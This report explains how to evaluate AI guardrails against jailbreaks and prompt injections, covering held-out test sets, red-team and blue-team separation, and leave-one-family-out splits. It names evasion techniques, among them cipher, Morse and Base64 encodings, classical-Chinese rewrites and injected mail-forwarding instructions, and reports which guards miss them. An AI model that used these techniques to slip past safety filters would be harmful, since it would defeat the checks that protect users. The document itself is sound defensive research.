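# Separating Red-Team and Blue-Team Roles and Using Held-Out Attacks to Test AI Guards

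## Guards, attacks and why a guard can fit its own tests

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots and AI assistants, takes in text and writes text in reply. Some of the incoming text comes from attackers, who may want the model to produce material it was trained to refuse or take an action its user never asked for. Many developers therefore run a second program, called a guard, guardrail or detector, alongside the model to flag or block hostile text.

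Builders need attacks to test a guard on, and the easiest to get are the ones they write themselves. The guard can end up fitted to those attacks, so that it catches nearly all of them but misses many that other people would send. A reliable test needs two long-standing practices. Security teams split their work between a red team, which attacks, and a blue team, which defends, and machine-learning researchers keep some data back for a final test.

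### What a guard is and where it sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guards against jailbreaks, describes a guard as a checkpoint that either allows or blocks what it checks. When it blocks, the user gets a stock refusal instead of the model's response. Most guards read the prompt before the model does, which also avoids running the model on a bad request. Others read the response before the user sees it. They can catch an attack whose prompt looked innocent, but they have to wait for the model to finish. A few monitor the model's internal activity while it runs, which requires access that customers of a commercial service don't have.

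The simplest guard is a set of rules, such as keyword lists or regular expressions that match patterns of characters. Rules need little computation and are easy to inspect, but they fail on wording that nobody anticipated. A fine-tuned classifier is a model, often a small one, that a developer has trained further on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. One example is Prompt Guard, which is built on a small language model called mDeBERTa. A prompted model is a general LLM that receives the text with an instruction to judge it. It tends to handle disguised intent better but uses much more computation.

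All of these guards can overfit, including those that nobody trained. A rule set can overfit through the patterns its developer adds, a classifier through the weights that training adjusts, and a prompted guard through rewrites of its instruction or the examples added to it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People use the names of attacks loosely, which matters for testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks largely by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the model's main user tries to get round the restrictions on its output. In a direct prompt injection, the main user tries to override instructions that should rank higher, such as the system prompt (the application developer's standing instructions). In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and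 the main user is often the victim. Injections work because an LLM receives instructions and data through the same channel and can't reliably tell them apart.

PIAtlas, a catalogue of injection techniques published in *SoK* (2026), separates the terms a little differently, defining a jailbreak by its goal and target and an injection by its mechanism. An attacker who gets a support bot to recommend a competitor has carried out an injection, even though this breaks only the application's own rules. The "grandma" exploit, a role-play prompt that coaxes forbidden material out of a model, is a jailbreak rather than an injection when the model has no system prompt, because there is no instruction to override. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the security foundation's list of risks, instead counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison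 (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

A dataset labelled "prompt injection" may contain many jailbreaks, or harmful requests with no trick in them. A guard built to find planted instructions in emails may score badly on such a dataset without having overfitted, because the dataset tests a different task.

### Two rates, a threshold and three kinds of data

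The detection rate is the share of attacks in the test that the guard flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Wang and colleagues report the share of attacks that pass the guard, which is 1 minus the detection rate for a guard in front of the model. They distinguish this from the attack success rate because an attack that passes the guard still has to work on the model behind it. If the detection rate is 60%, 40% of attacks reach the model, but fewer may succeed.

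Most classifiers give each input a score, say between 0 and 1, and the guard flags inputs that score above a threshold the developer picks. With a lower threshold, the guard catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. A guard that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) retrained a guard on new jailbreaks, then reset the threshold so that the system refused as often as before. This ensured that any gain in detection didn't come merely from the guard becoming stricter.

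The data come in three kinds, which differ in what the author may do with them:

- Training data change the guard directly, by adjusting a classifier's weights or by supplying the examples in a prompted guard's instructions.
- The development set is for reading and tuning: the author looks at what the guard missed, fixes it, moves the threshold and runs the set again.
- The held-out set is only for measuring. Neither the author nor the training process sees it.

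Whether an example is held-out data or development data depends on how it is used, whatever its file is called. If the guard's author reads a missed attack from the held-out set and writes a rule to catch it, that attack becomes development data.

### How a guard gets to 99%

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which a single developer builds a guard for an email assistant, an LLM that reads incoming mail, summarises it and drafts replies. The developer collects 1,000 benign messages and writes 200 attacks in five families of 40. The attacks in a family share a technique, a source or a generator. The first version of the guard misses a fair number of the attacks. The developer reads the misses, fixes the guard and runs the test again. After several rounds, the guard catches 198 of the 200 attacks, or 99%.

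That score can drift away from the guard's real ability by three routes.

**Training on the test attacks.** If the 200 attacks, or near copies of them, are in the training data, a classifier can score well by remembering them. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a public detector, reached a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data, and an F1 of zero on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 examples new to it. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The paper attributes these results to memorization. I would put it less strongly, because JBB-Behaviors consists of openly harmful requests and harmless counterparts, and an injection detector has no particular reason to flag a bluntly worded request for malware.

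Memorization doesn't require exact copies, either. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) describes how a classifier can learn what a dataset looks like. If every text in one format is an attack and every text from a corpus of office email is benign, the classifier only has to recognise the format. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Fomin's classifier scored 0.996 on ordinary splits and 0.912 on datasets it had never seen.

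The developer of the email assistant **patched the guard until it caught the developer's own attacks**, which needs no machine learning. Suppose the guard misses an attack that tells the assistant to "forward this thread to the address below", and the developer adds a rule for that phrase. The score goes up by half a point, but the rule would miss the same request from someone who wrote "send a copy of our conversation to accounts".

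How well a patch works against new variants of an attack depends a lot on how the developer makes it. Peng and colleagues tested this on six jailbreak strategies. They let a defence see one successful example of each, then tested it on fresh attacks of the same kind and on variants it had not seen. For attacks written in cipher, the seen kind used a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes and the variant used Morse code. A fine-tuned guard cut the success rate of attacks by 99.6% on the seen kind and by 93.6% on the variants. Regular expressions did nearly as well on the seen kind but lost much more of their effect on the variants. The fine-tuned guard was trained on many similar attacks that an LLM had generated from each example. The share of attacks that succeeded across both tests fell from about 12% without these extra attacks to about 1.3% with the most the team generated.

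So patches can generalize, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view. But Morse-code and Caesar-cipher attacks are closely related, and these results, on models from 2024, provide little evidence about whether patches generalize to a technique unlike any of the examples.

Patching is also unavoidable. On 30 March 2026, the security company Sangfor put a guard into production that was trained on about 200,000 records, most of them made by its own blue team. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that monitoring between April and June found threats that got past the guard. The company selected six, including requests rewritten in classical Chinese, requests disguised in mathematical symbols and requests for help with gambling, and trained a new version of the guard for each. That is the right response to a live threat, but the threat can then no longer be used to test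 how the new version handles unfamiliar attacks. If a version has trained on classical-Chinese rewrites, catching them shows only that the fix worked.

**Choosing among versions by their test score** can inflate the reported result even if nobody trains on the test or reads it. The developer builds several versions of the guard, tests them all and keeps the best. Suppose ten versions would each catch 90% of attacks of this sort in the long run. On a test of 200 attacks, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. If the ten scores are independent, the best will on average be about 3.3 points too high, so the developer reports about 93% for a guard whose true rate is 90%. Versions of one guard share most of their mistakes, which shrinks the effect, while a smaller test enlarges it. This route is usually the mildest of the three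 and the easiest to overlook, and it affects a held-out set as much as any other if the developer keeps reusing it.

### What 60% on outside attacks can and cannot mean

The developer now gets 300 attacks that other people wrote, 50 in each of six families, and runs the finished guard on them once. The guard catches 48, 45, 40, 29, 13 and 5 attacks in the six families, for a total of 180 out of 300, or 60%.

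No family's catch rate is close to the 60% average. The guard catches 96% of one family and 10% of another, and the average comes from a test mix that gives every family equal weight. If real attackers mostly used the technique that the guard catches 5 times in 50, it would catch closer to 10% of attacks in practice. Real guards can have similar spreads. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guard model, and found that it blocked 72% of plain harmful prompts, 50% of jailbreaks made by a method called SmartGPT, 20% of those hidden in program code and 12% of those encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits.

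The developer could not have predicted from the guard's score of 99%, or 198 out of 200, that it would stop only 60% of outside attacks. The score is still useful as a record that the guard handles those 198 known cases and should go on handling them.

Overfitting may not account for all 39 points. The outside attacks may be harder, or may include jailbreaks or harmful requests that an email guard was never meant to stop. They may also arrive in another form. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns that text in retrieval and tool-use settings can differ statistically from the chat prompts on which people often test detectors. Running both the first, unpatched version of the guard and the last version on the outside attacks would help separate these explanations. If the patches raised the score on the developer's own attacks but left the outside score unchanged, the guard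 learned little beyond the developer's attacks. If both scores rose, much of the remaining gap is probably due to a difference in difficulty.

The guard could also catch fewer than 60% of other attacks. The 300 attacks are a fixed list written by people who had never seen this guard, and NIST cautions that evaluations may understate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can achieve. Neither number measures how many of the 1,000 benign messages the guard flags.

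Young (2025) found a similar pattern in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, which tested publicly available guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 that he created for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. These accuracies pool attacks with benign text, and the public set contains about 500 harmless chats while the new set has only 10 benign prompts. For some guards, this badly distorts the comparison. Google's ShieldGemma-9B appears to drop by 27.8 points, but much of its public score comes from benign text, nearly all of which it passes, and it catches only about a third of the public attacks. Calculated from Young's separate figures for harmful and benign prompts, its detection rate falls by less than ten points. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard-8B's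 detection rate falls by more than fifty points, so its drop is real.

Young says that he cannot prove that contamination of the training data caused the drop, and that a change in the kind of prompt could also explain it. His new prompts put their intent inside a plausible business or research setting. In one, a self-described vendor asks how to get into a company's vendor database. He also acknowledges that he may have favoured styles of attack that he expected to succeed. A person who writes attacks to expose guards may make them too hard, just as the email developer, who wants the guard to pass, may make them too easy.

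I also don't think the size of the drop is a good way to rank guards, although Young recommends generalization over overall accuracy as the primary measure. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop in his results, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it was right about half the time on both sets. A guard that caught nothing would show no drop in detection. It is more useful to compare detection rates on outside attacks, with every guard held to the same false-positive rate.

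## Separating attacker and defender when one person writes both

The developer of the email assistant wrote both the guard and the 200 attacks used to test it, on which the guard scored 99%. Hiring a red team would separate the two jobs, but many developers work alone. They can still get part of the benefit, because a red team's independence comes from several arrangements, only some of which need a second person.

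### The parts of independence

The most obvious way to separate the two roles is to use attacks the defender didn't write, because one person's attacks share a vocabulary, a set of languages and an idea of what an attack looks like. A lone developer can collect other people's published attacks, but someone else has to write new ones aimed at this particular assistant.

A guard's author who knows the attacks can fit the guard to them, which makes the test too easy. An attacker who knows the guard can aim at its weak points, which makes the test harder and often more realistic, since real attackers can probe a guard too. Hiding the attacks from the guard's author therefore matters more than hiding the guard from the attacker. A lone developer can avoid seeing collected attacks by never opening the file, but this doesn't work for attacks they wrote themselves.

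Two people can produce attacks and a guard as similar as one person's if they use the same list of known jailbreaks, the same dataset or the same LLM. A lone developer can avoid much of this similarity by using different sources and models for the attacks and the guard.

A developer working alone can also separate the roles by finishing the attacks before changing the guard, though they may need a second person as a witness. This order prevents them from softening the attacks to suit the change. Attacks written afterwards are good for finding new holes, but their author already knows roughly what the guard will catch.

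The last part is interest, meaning what each person gains from the score. A developer who wants to release the guard gains from a high score, and a tester paid for each successful attack gains from a low one. Developers can't remove their own interest, but they can limit its influence by deciding in advance what score the guard needs for release. Companies that test their own guards have the same problem. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which presents an independent test of guards, notes that Guardrails AI runs a public index of such products and that the company's own models are top performers in several categories. The index may be fair, but readers can't easily tell whether the company's choice of tests favoured its models.

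### Why separate work can give the same mistakes

Even two people who never communicate may overlook the same things. Software engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and a majority vote of the versions decides each output. The vote is most useful when the teams make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program from the same specification to decide whether radar reflections justified launching an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project and answered their questions by email. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the same faults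 from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time, but their failures clustered. If program *i* fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on an input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of P₀pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) over all the programs. Two or more should fail together with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. That comes to about 127 joint failures in a million inputs, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

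The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong answer when the computer rounds its numbers. Experience did not prevent shared faults, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people into the same error. They limited their conclusion to this one fairly small program and did not claim that N-version programming never works. Some of its proponents criticized the experiment anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misstating what it had done.

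The same mechanism can inflate a guard's score. Suppose real attackers use ten techniques equally often, five obvious and five obscure. The guard's developer thinks of each obvious technique with probability 0.9 and each obscure one with probability 0.2, and the guard catches those techniques and no others. On average, it catches (5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.2) / 10 = 55% of real attacks.

Now a red-teamer who has never met the developer writes one attack for every technique that comes to mind, and each technique comes to mind with the same probability as it did for the developer. On average, this produces 4.5 obvious attacks and 1 obscure one. The guard catches 4.5 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 4.25 of these 5.5 attacks, or 77%. The test overstates the guard's catch rate by 22 percentage points even though neither person saw the other's work.

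The comparison with programming is inexact because Knight and Leveson's students were all trying to get the right answer, while a red-teamer is looking for the guard's mistakes. A red-teamer who can send messages to the guard and see what it blocks will soon run out of obvious techniques that work and start trying obscure ones. Shared blind spots are therefore a bigger problem for a fixed list of attacks, written without access to the guard, than for a live attempt to break it. For a fixed list, finding an attacker with a different background helps more than keeping two similar people apart.

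### What NIST requires of assessors and penetration testers

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) defines independent assessors mostly by their lack of any conflict of interest over the development, operation or management of the system. They don't assess their own work or advocate for the organisation that hires them. They may come from another part of the same organisation or from outside it.

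The catalogue applies the same idea to penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. All parties agree on the rules before the test begins. The testers need demonstrable skill, and in a standard test they start with full knowledge of the system. NIST therefore doesn't object to attackers who know the defence well, as long as they have no stake in how it performs.

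How much independence an organisation needs depends on how much harm a failure would do. NIST publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. The moderate and high baselines include independent assessors, but only the high baseline includes independent penetration testers. None includes red-team exercises, which imitate an attack on the whole organisation, so organisations decide for themselves whether to hold them. NIST did not change these rules when it updated its catalogue of controls in August 2025.

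These are general rules for information systems and may not apply to an independent developer's email guard, but their provision for small organisations is still useful. NIST says that when people close to the system have to assess it, independent experts can carefully review the results. The email developer may not find anyone willing to write 300 attacks, but a colleague could check the test plan, records and arithmetic in a few hours.

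### A procedure for one developer

The six steps below apply these ideas to someone working alone. Each comes with reasoning but no experimental evidence. A determined developer can get around all of them, so they work best for people who want an unbiased result and don't trust their good intentions to produce one.

1. **Write the threat model first.** This is a page or so on who the attackers are, what they can send, what they want and what the guard must let through. For the email assistant, the attacker might be any stranger who can send a message and wants the assistant to forward private mail. With a dated page, the developer can't look at a missed attack and decide that stopping it was never the guard's job. The developer can still cheat by writing a narrow page that covers only what the guard already does. An honest page can cause trouble too, because anything it omits is likely to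 be missing from both the guard and the attacks. Outside attackers should therefore write down their own ideas before they read it.

2. **Write the attacks and hash them before editing the guard.** A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different string. The developer sends the hash to a colleague or posts it somewhere that records the date. Anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it hasn't changed, so the developer can't quietly drop or soften the attacks that a new version misses. But a developer could hash five sets and later produce only the most flattering one. The hash also can't make the developer forget the attacks. They belong in the development set, and later in the regression suite, but they can never be a held-out set for a guard by the same author.

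3. **Take the held-out attacks from outside.** The developer names the sources in advance, and a script draws a fixed number of attacks at random from each family. No other step does much about the developer's own blind spots. The developer can defeat it by trying several sources and keeping the one with the best score, or by throwing out missed attacks as "irrelevant" after the run. There is an honest difficulty as well. Someone who never reads the attacks can't remove mislabelled ones or turn chat prompts into believable emails. A friend could do this in an afternoon. Otherwise, a script can put every attack into the same email format, and the developer has to accept some bad examples.

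4. **Keep them where only the test runner can read them.** The test runner is the program that feeds inputs to the guard and counts the results. The held-out file can sit encrypted in a separate repository, with a key that only the runner uses. This prevents accidents, such as a training script that picks up every file in the project or an AI coding assistant that reads the test while fixing the guard. The guard itself can leak the attacks, since it has to receive each one to judge it. If it logs its inputs, the developer ends up with the whole set, so the runner should cut off the guard's network access and delete its logs. A lone developer controls all of these settings and can undo them in a minute. For real secrecy, somebody else has to hold the key.

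5. **Return totals, not failed prompts.** The runner reports that the guard caught 180 of 300 attacks, along with the number of benign messages it flagged. Without the text of the misses, the developer can't add a rule for a phrase in one of them. It is still possible to extract information slowly, by adding a rule, running the test again and seeing whether 180 becomes 181. Totals for each family reveal more than a single total, but it is often worth knowing that the guard caught only 5 of 50 in one family. The developer can then look for other examples of that technique to train on, though the family then no longer counts as held out.

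6. **Log every look.** For each run, the runner records the date, the hash of the guard and the totals, including when the run crashes or the result is disappointing. Readers who learn that a reported score was the best of 40 runs will know to discount it. The developer could edit the log or run a private copy of the test somewhere else. NIST warns of a similar risk in its rules on audit records: people with privileged access may tamper with records of their own activity. Its remedies include write-once storage and a physically separate system. A lone developer can get close by having the runner email each entry to a colleague.

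A colleague with only an hour to spare would help most by choosing the sources in step 3 and holding the key in step 4. Doing both removes the developer's easiest ways to influence the score, deliberately or not.

### When one language model writes both sides

Many developers now ask an LLM to write their attacks. If the same model also writes the guard's training examples, it will tend to repeat the same techniques and phrasing in both sets, and the guard can learn to recognise those instead of the attack. If the model refuses to write some kinds of attack, neither set will contain them. Splitting one batch from the model into a training half and a test half doesn't help, since the halves differ only in their individual prompts.

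A recent repeat of the 1986 experiment suggests that using another company's model for the attacks may help less than one would hope. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200-test entry check and went on to be tested on the million random inputs.

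Most of the programs were excellent, and 27 never failed. The other 21 often failed together. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if programs failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Ron and colleagues also traced some failures to an ambiguity in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had not blamed their own specification for the common faults.

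This evidence about guards is indirect, because each configuration wrote one program for one specification, and a geometry problem with a single right answer gives models less room to differ than a request for creative attacks does. Some of the variety was still useful. When Ron and colleagues let every possible trio of programs vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. A developer with a budget for 300 generated attacks should probably take 100 from each of three companies' models rather than 300 from one, but shouldn't treat the three batches as independent tests.

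A developer can also train an attacker model and a guard against each other. In each round, the attacker earns a reward for attacks that get past the guard, and the guard then trains on those attacks. The guard sees far more attacks than a person could write, and the attacker has to adapt as the guard improves. But the guard's score against this attacker covers only the attacks that the attacker can find. The attacker may use a few techniques until the guard learns them, then switch to others while the guard forgets the old ones. Both models may also drift towards strange text that no human attacker would send. Retesting the guard on attacks saved from earlier rounds would reveal forgetting. The developer has to test the guard on attacks from other sources to learn how it handles them.

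### Getting other people to attack the guard

The cheapest way to get a human attacker may be to trade guards with another developer and attack each other's. Van hamme's *Lessons from the Blue41 x OWASP workshop on breaking AI guardrails* describes a session run with OWASP by Blue41, a security company with ties to the Belgian university KU Leuven. Security professionals from finance, government and consultancies built guards to protect secrets in a vulnerable AI application, then attacked each other's guards. They extracted every secret within 40 minutes. According to Van hamme, they found kinds of attack that the guards' rules did not cover, not just new wordings of blocked ones.

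The result shows that outsiders can quickly find holes in guards built at a workshop, but it is limited evidence about guards in general. Van hamme doesn't give the number of participants or attempts, so readers can't calculate a detection rate. His company sells software that monitors how AI agents behave, and he presents such monitoring as the necessary addition to guards.

Two lone developers could copy the format. Each gives the other access to a running guard, without its code, and an explanation of what the application does. They attack for an agreed number of hours, and each sees only totals until the end. The attack texts then go into the development sets. The explanation deserves some care because, as Van hamme points out, injections depend heavily on the application, and an attack on a sales assistant may look nothing like one on an agent that handles insurance claims. Friends may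 go easy on each other, so it makes sense to keep score. If they have read the same articles about jailbreaks, they may also share blind spots, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

Independent benchmarks of guard products remove the vendor's control over the test. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* presents one called BELLS, built by CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation. The dataset has 990 plain prompts, split equally between benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 variants that use three families of jailbreaks. In January and February 2025, the team ran the benchmark on five specialised guards and several general LLMs. It simply asked the LLMs to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

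The general models did better overall. ProtectAI's LLM Guard performed well on some sophisticated jailbreaks but caught none that used certain simple encodings. Some guards reacted to the jailbreak rather than the request inside it, so they flagged even a jailbreak that asked for a hot chocolate recipe. The vendors' products have presumably changed since early 2025, so the ranking is little help in deciding what to buy now.

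Detecting jailbroken harmful prompts counts for 25% of the overall score, detecting plain harmful prompts for another 25%, and false positives on plain benign prompts for 50%. The score therefore partly measures a different task for products that detect only jailbreaks or injections. The team replies that a filter in real use has to handle a wide range of threats, which is a fair requirement if a buyer wants one filter for everything. The scoring is less of an excuse for LLM Guard's failure on encoded jailbreaks.

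The BELLS team keeps most of its prompts private so that vendors can't tune their guards to them. But small developers can use a private benchmark only if its owner agrees to test their guard.

A bug bounty pays outsiders for successful attacks, so they gain when the guard fails. Anthropic has used bounties to test its Constitutional Classifiers, guards that it trains on text written by an LLM from a list of rules about harmful and harmless content. A guard trained on model-written data needs an outside check, and these tests come close to one because the attackers are people with their own ideas. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne that asked participants for universal jailbreaks, defined here as single strategies that would get detailed answers to most of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants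 worked for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing found two classes of attack that could get past the guards, though they call the earlier results promising. Anthropic then tested a guard of the older design alongside new ones, this time with eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

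| Guard | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, which checks the prompt and the response separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage system, in which a cheap guard passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |

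Cunningham and colleagues divide by the number of attempts because participants spent different amounts of effort on each system. The newer guards look about twice as good, but the counts are small. If the older design and the exchange classifier had the same true rate, and attempts were independent, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of their combined 15 vulnerabilities by chance about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments for the two-stage system, so its row is harder to compare with the others.

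A bounty is not fully independent when the guard's maker runs it. Anthropic chose the questions for its bounty, set the prizes and used LLMs to grade the answers. Participants still had much better incentives than a developer testing alone. They could also adjust their attacks in response to what the guard did, which isn't possible with a fixed list of attacks. However, a bounty doesn't give a detection rate, only a count of the holes people found for a given effort and prize.

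The zero in the last row depends on who was looking for attacks. No bounty participant found an attack that answered all eight questions with the two-stage system in place, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic's final system adds a check on the model's internal activity that takes little compute, and it refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on this system without finding an attack that answered all eight questions in detail. Because experts broke the two-stage system after bounty participants had failed to, this result is better evidence of how much work such an attack takes than of whether one exists.

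## Holding out whole attack families

A developer who has attacks written by other people will probably train the guard on some of them and test it on the rest. How the developer divides them matters as much as who wrote them. Developers usually set aside a random fifth of the attacks for the test, which makes it much easier than it looks.

### Why a random split leaks

Suppose the email developer made a family of 40 attacks by filling in each of five templates eight times, with a different recipient, greeting and deadline each time. In a random split, each attack has an 80% chance of going into the training data. A test attack shares its template with seven others, and the chance that all seven also went into the test is about 0.2⁷, or 1 in 78,000. So even though no attack appears twice, the guard has trained on nearly the same text as almost every test attack, and the test measures little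 more than whether it remembers the five templates.

Real collections also contain this kind of repetition. *DriftNet* (2026) presents a detector of prompt injection in AI agents, built on 12,536 records of agents carrying out tasks. Many of the records, including benign ones, share a task template. The collection comes with an ordinary split and one that never puts the same template in both training and test. All the DriftNet experiments use the second split, because a detector could otherwise score well by recognising the task.

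### Four ways to keep related attacks together

Each of the following procedures moves a whole group of related examples to one side of the split. They differ in how large the group is.

1. **Group near-duplicates.** Standardise the text, delete exact copies, link any two texts that are more similar than some chosen level, and assign each linked cluster as a unit. Standardising should be gentle. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* unifies character encodings and collapses repeated spaces but keeps punctuation and common words, which can be signs of an attack. This procedure tests the guard on new wording.
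2. **Leave out one family.** Label every attack with its family, train on all families but one, test on that one, and repeat until each family has had its turn. The email developer would train on 160 attacks and test on 40, five times over. This tests the guard on a new technique.
3. **Leave out one dataset.** Do the same with sources instead of techniques, and give benign datasets a turn too. This tests the guard on text that somebody else collected and formatted.
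4. **Leave out one category.** Remove every jailbreak, or every indirect injection, whichever dataset it came from. This tests the guard on a type of attack for which it has no examples at all.

The first procedure takes little enough work to run alongside an ordinary split. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial-style guard on public datasets, runs both and treats the difference between the two F1 scores as a sign of leakage. Its main results still come from the ordinary split. If the two scores differ, the grouped score is the better estimate of how the guard handles new wording. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the Gate AI evaluation also leaves out whole datasets to test whether one threshold works on data from a new source.

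Rotating through the families requires the developer to retrain the guard from scratch each time, so it doesn't work for rules and instructions written by someone who has already read every family.

Rotation also tests the training method rather than the guard that gets released. Five rounds produce five guards, and the developer will probably release a sixth, trained on all the families. The average score across rounds is a good way to choose between training methods. To test the released guard, the developer needs more attack families that no version has trained on, and these usually have to come from outside.

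### One fold of a leave-one-dataset-out test

Suppose there are K datasets, D₁ to D_K. For each dataset Dᵢ, the score is

LODOᵢ = Metric(f₍₋ᵢ₎, Dᵢ)

where f₍₋ᵢ₎ is the guard trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and the metric can be accuracy, detection rate or anything else the developer wants to measure. One round of training and testing is called a fold.

Fomin ran this test on 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. He merged two datasets because both consisted of attempts to extract the same password under an identical system prompt, which left 17 folds. His guards were linear probes. A probe runs a text through an LLM, records the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) at the end of the user's message, and uses a weighted sum of them to estimate how likely the text is to be an attack.

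In one fold, Fomin left out LLMail, a set of 9,998 attack emails from a prompt-injection challenge run by Microsoft. He trained a probe on the other 16 datasets, about 95,000 texts, and then ran it on LLMail, flagging any email that scored above 0.5. The probe detected 71.4% of the attacks.

Fomin then returned LLMail to the training data and held out other datasets in turn. When Enron, a collection of ordinary office email, was held out, the probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of Enron messages, compared with 0.8% for a probe trained on other Enron messages. Without Enron, most of the email in the training data came from LLMail and BIPIA, which both consist almost entirely of attacks, so the probe may have learned to flag email in general. Fomin didn't test that explanation. A developer who holds out only attacks would miss this problem.

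### How much the score falls

Fomin's scores of 0.996 on ordinary splits and 0.912 on unseen datasets are AUCs, or areas under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Both scores are for probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The ordinary test was five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The probe ranked about 4 in 1,000 pairs wrongly in that test, and about 88 in 1,000 when whole datasets were left out. The gap between the two scores was 8.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.0 for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. All four models scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, so these differences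 could not be seen from those scores.

Six of the datasets come with an official test split, which many developers would accept as held-out data. The probe's AUC on those splits was 0.997, because the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts. Accuracy on five of the six was far above 90%, or close to it, and for four of them it fell by more than 16 points when the whole dataset was left out:

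| Dataset | Accuracy on the official test split | Accuracy with the dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (benign email) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (overridden instructions) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
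| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the gaps are approximate. The gap for Deepset is small partly because the probe did badly on the dataset's official split, which has only 116 texts.

The AUC of 0.912 also needs care because Fomin pooled the scores of 17 different probes. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when each ranks its own data well. Cross-validation also pools scores, but its five probes train on nearly the same mixture and should be more alike. AUCs within a single dataset avoid this problem. They ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 across the datasets with both attacks and benign texts, so the probes ranked new data poorly on some sources and almost perfectly on others.

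### Learning where a prompt came from

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign texts, so recognising which of these 11 datasets a text comes from is enough to classify it correctly. Every attack in Mosscap, for instance, comes with the same system prompt about a secret password, which can identify the dataset.

The datasets are very easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset each text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. But single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap, because on five datasets that mix attacks with benign texts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out of training.

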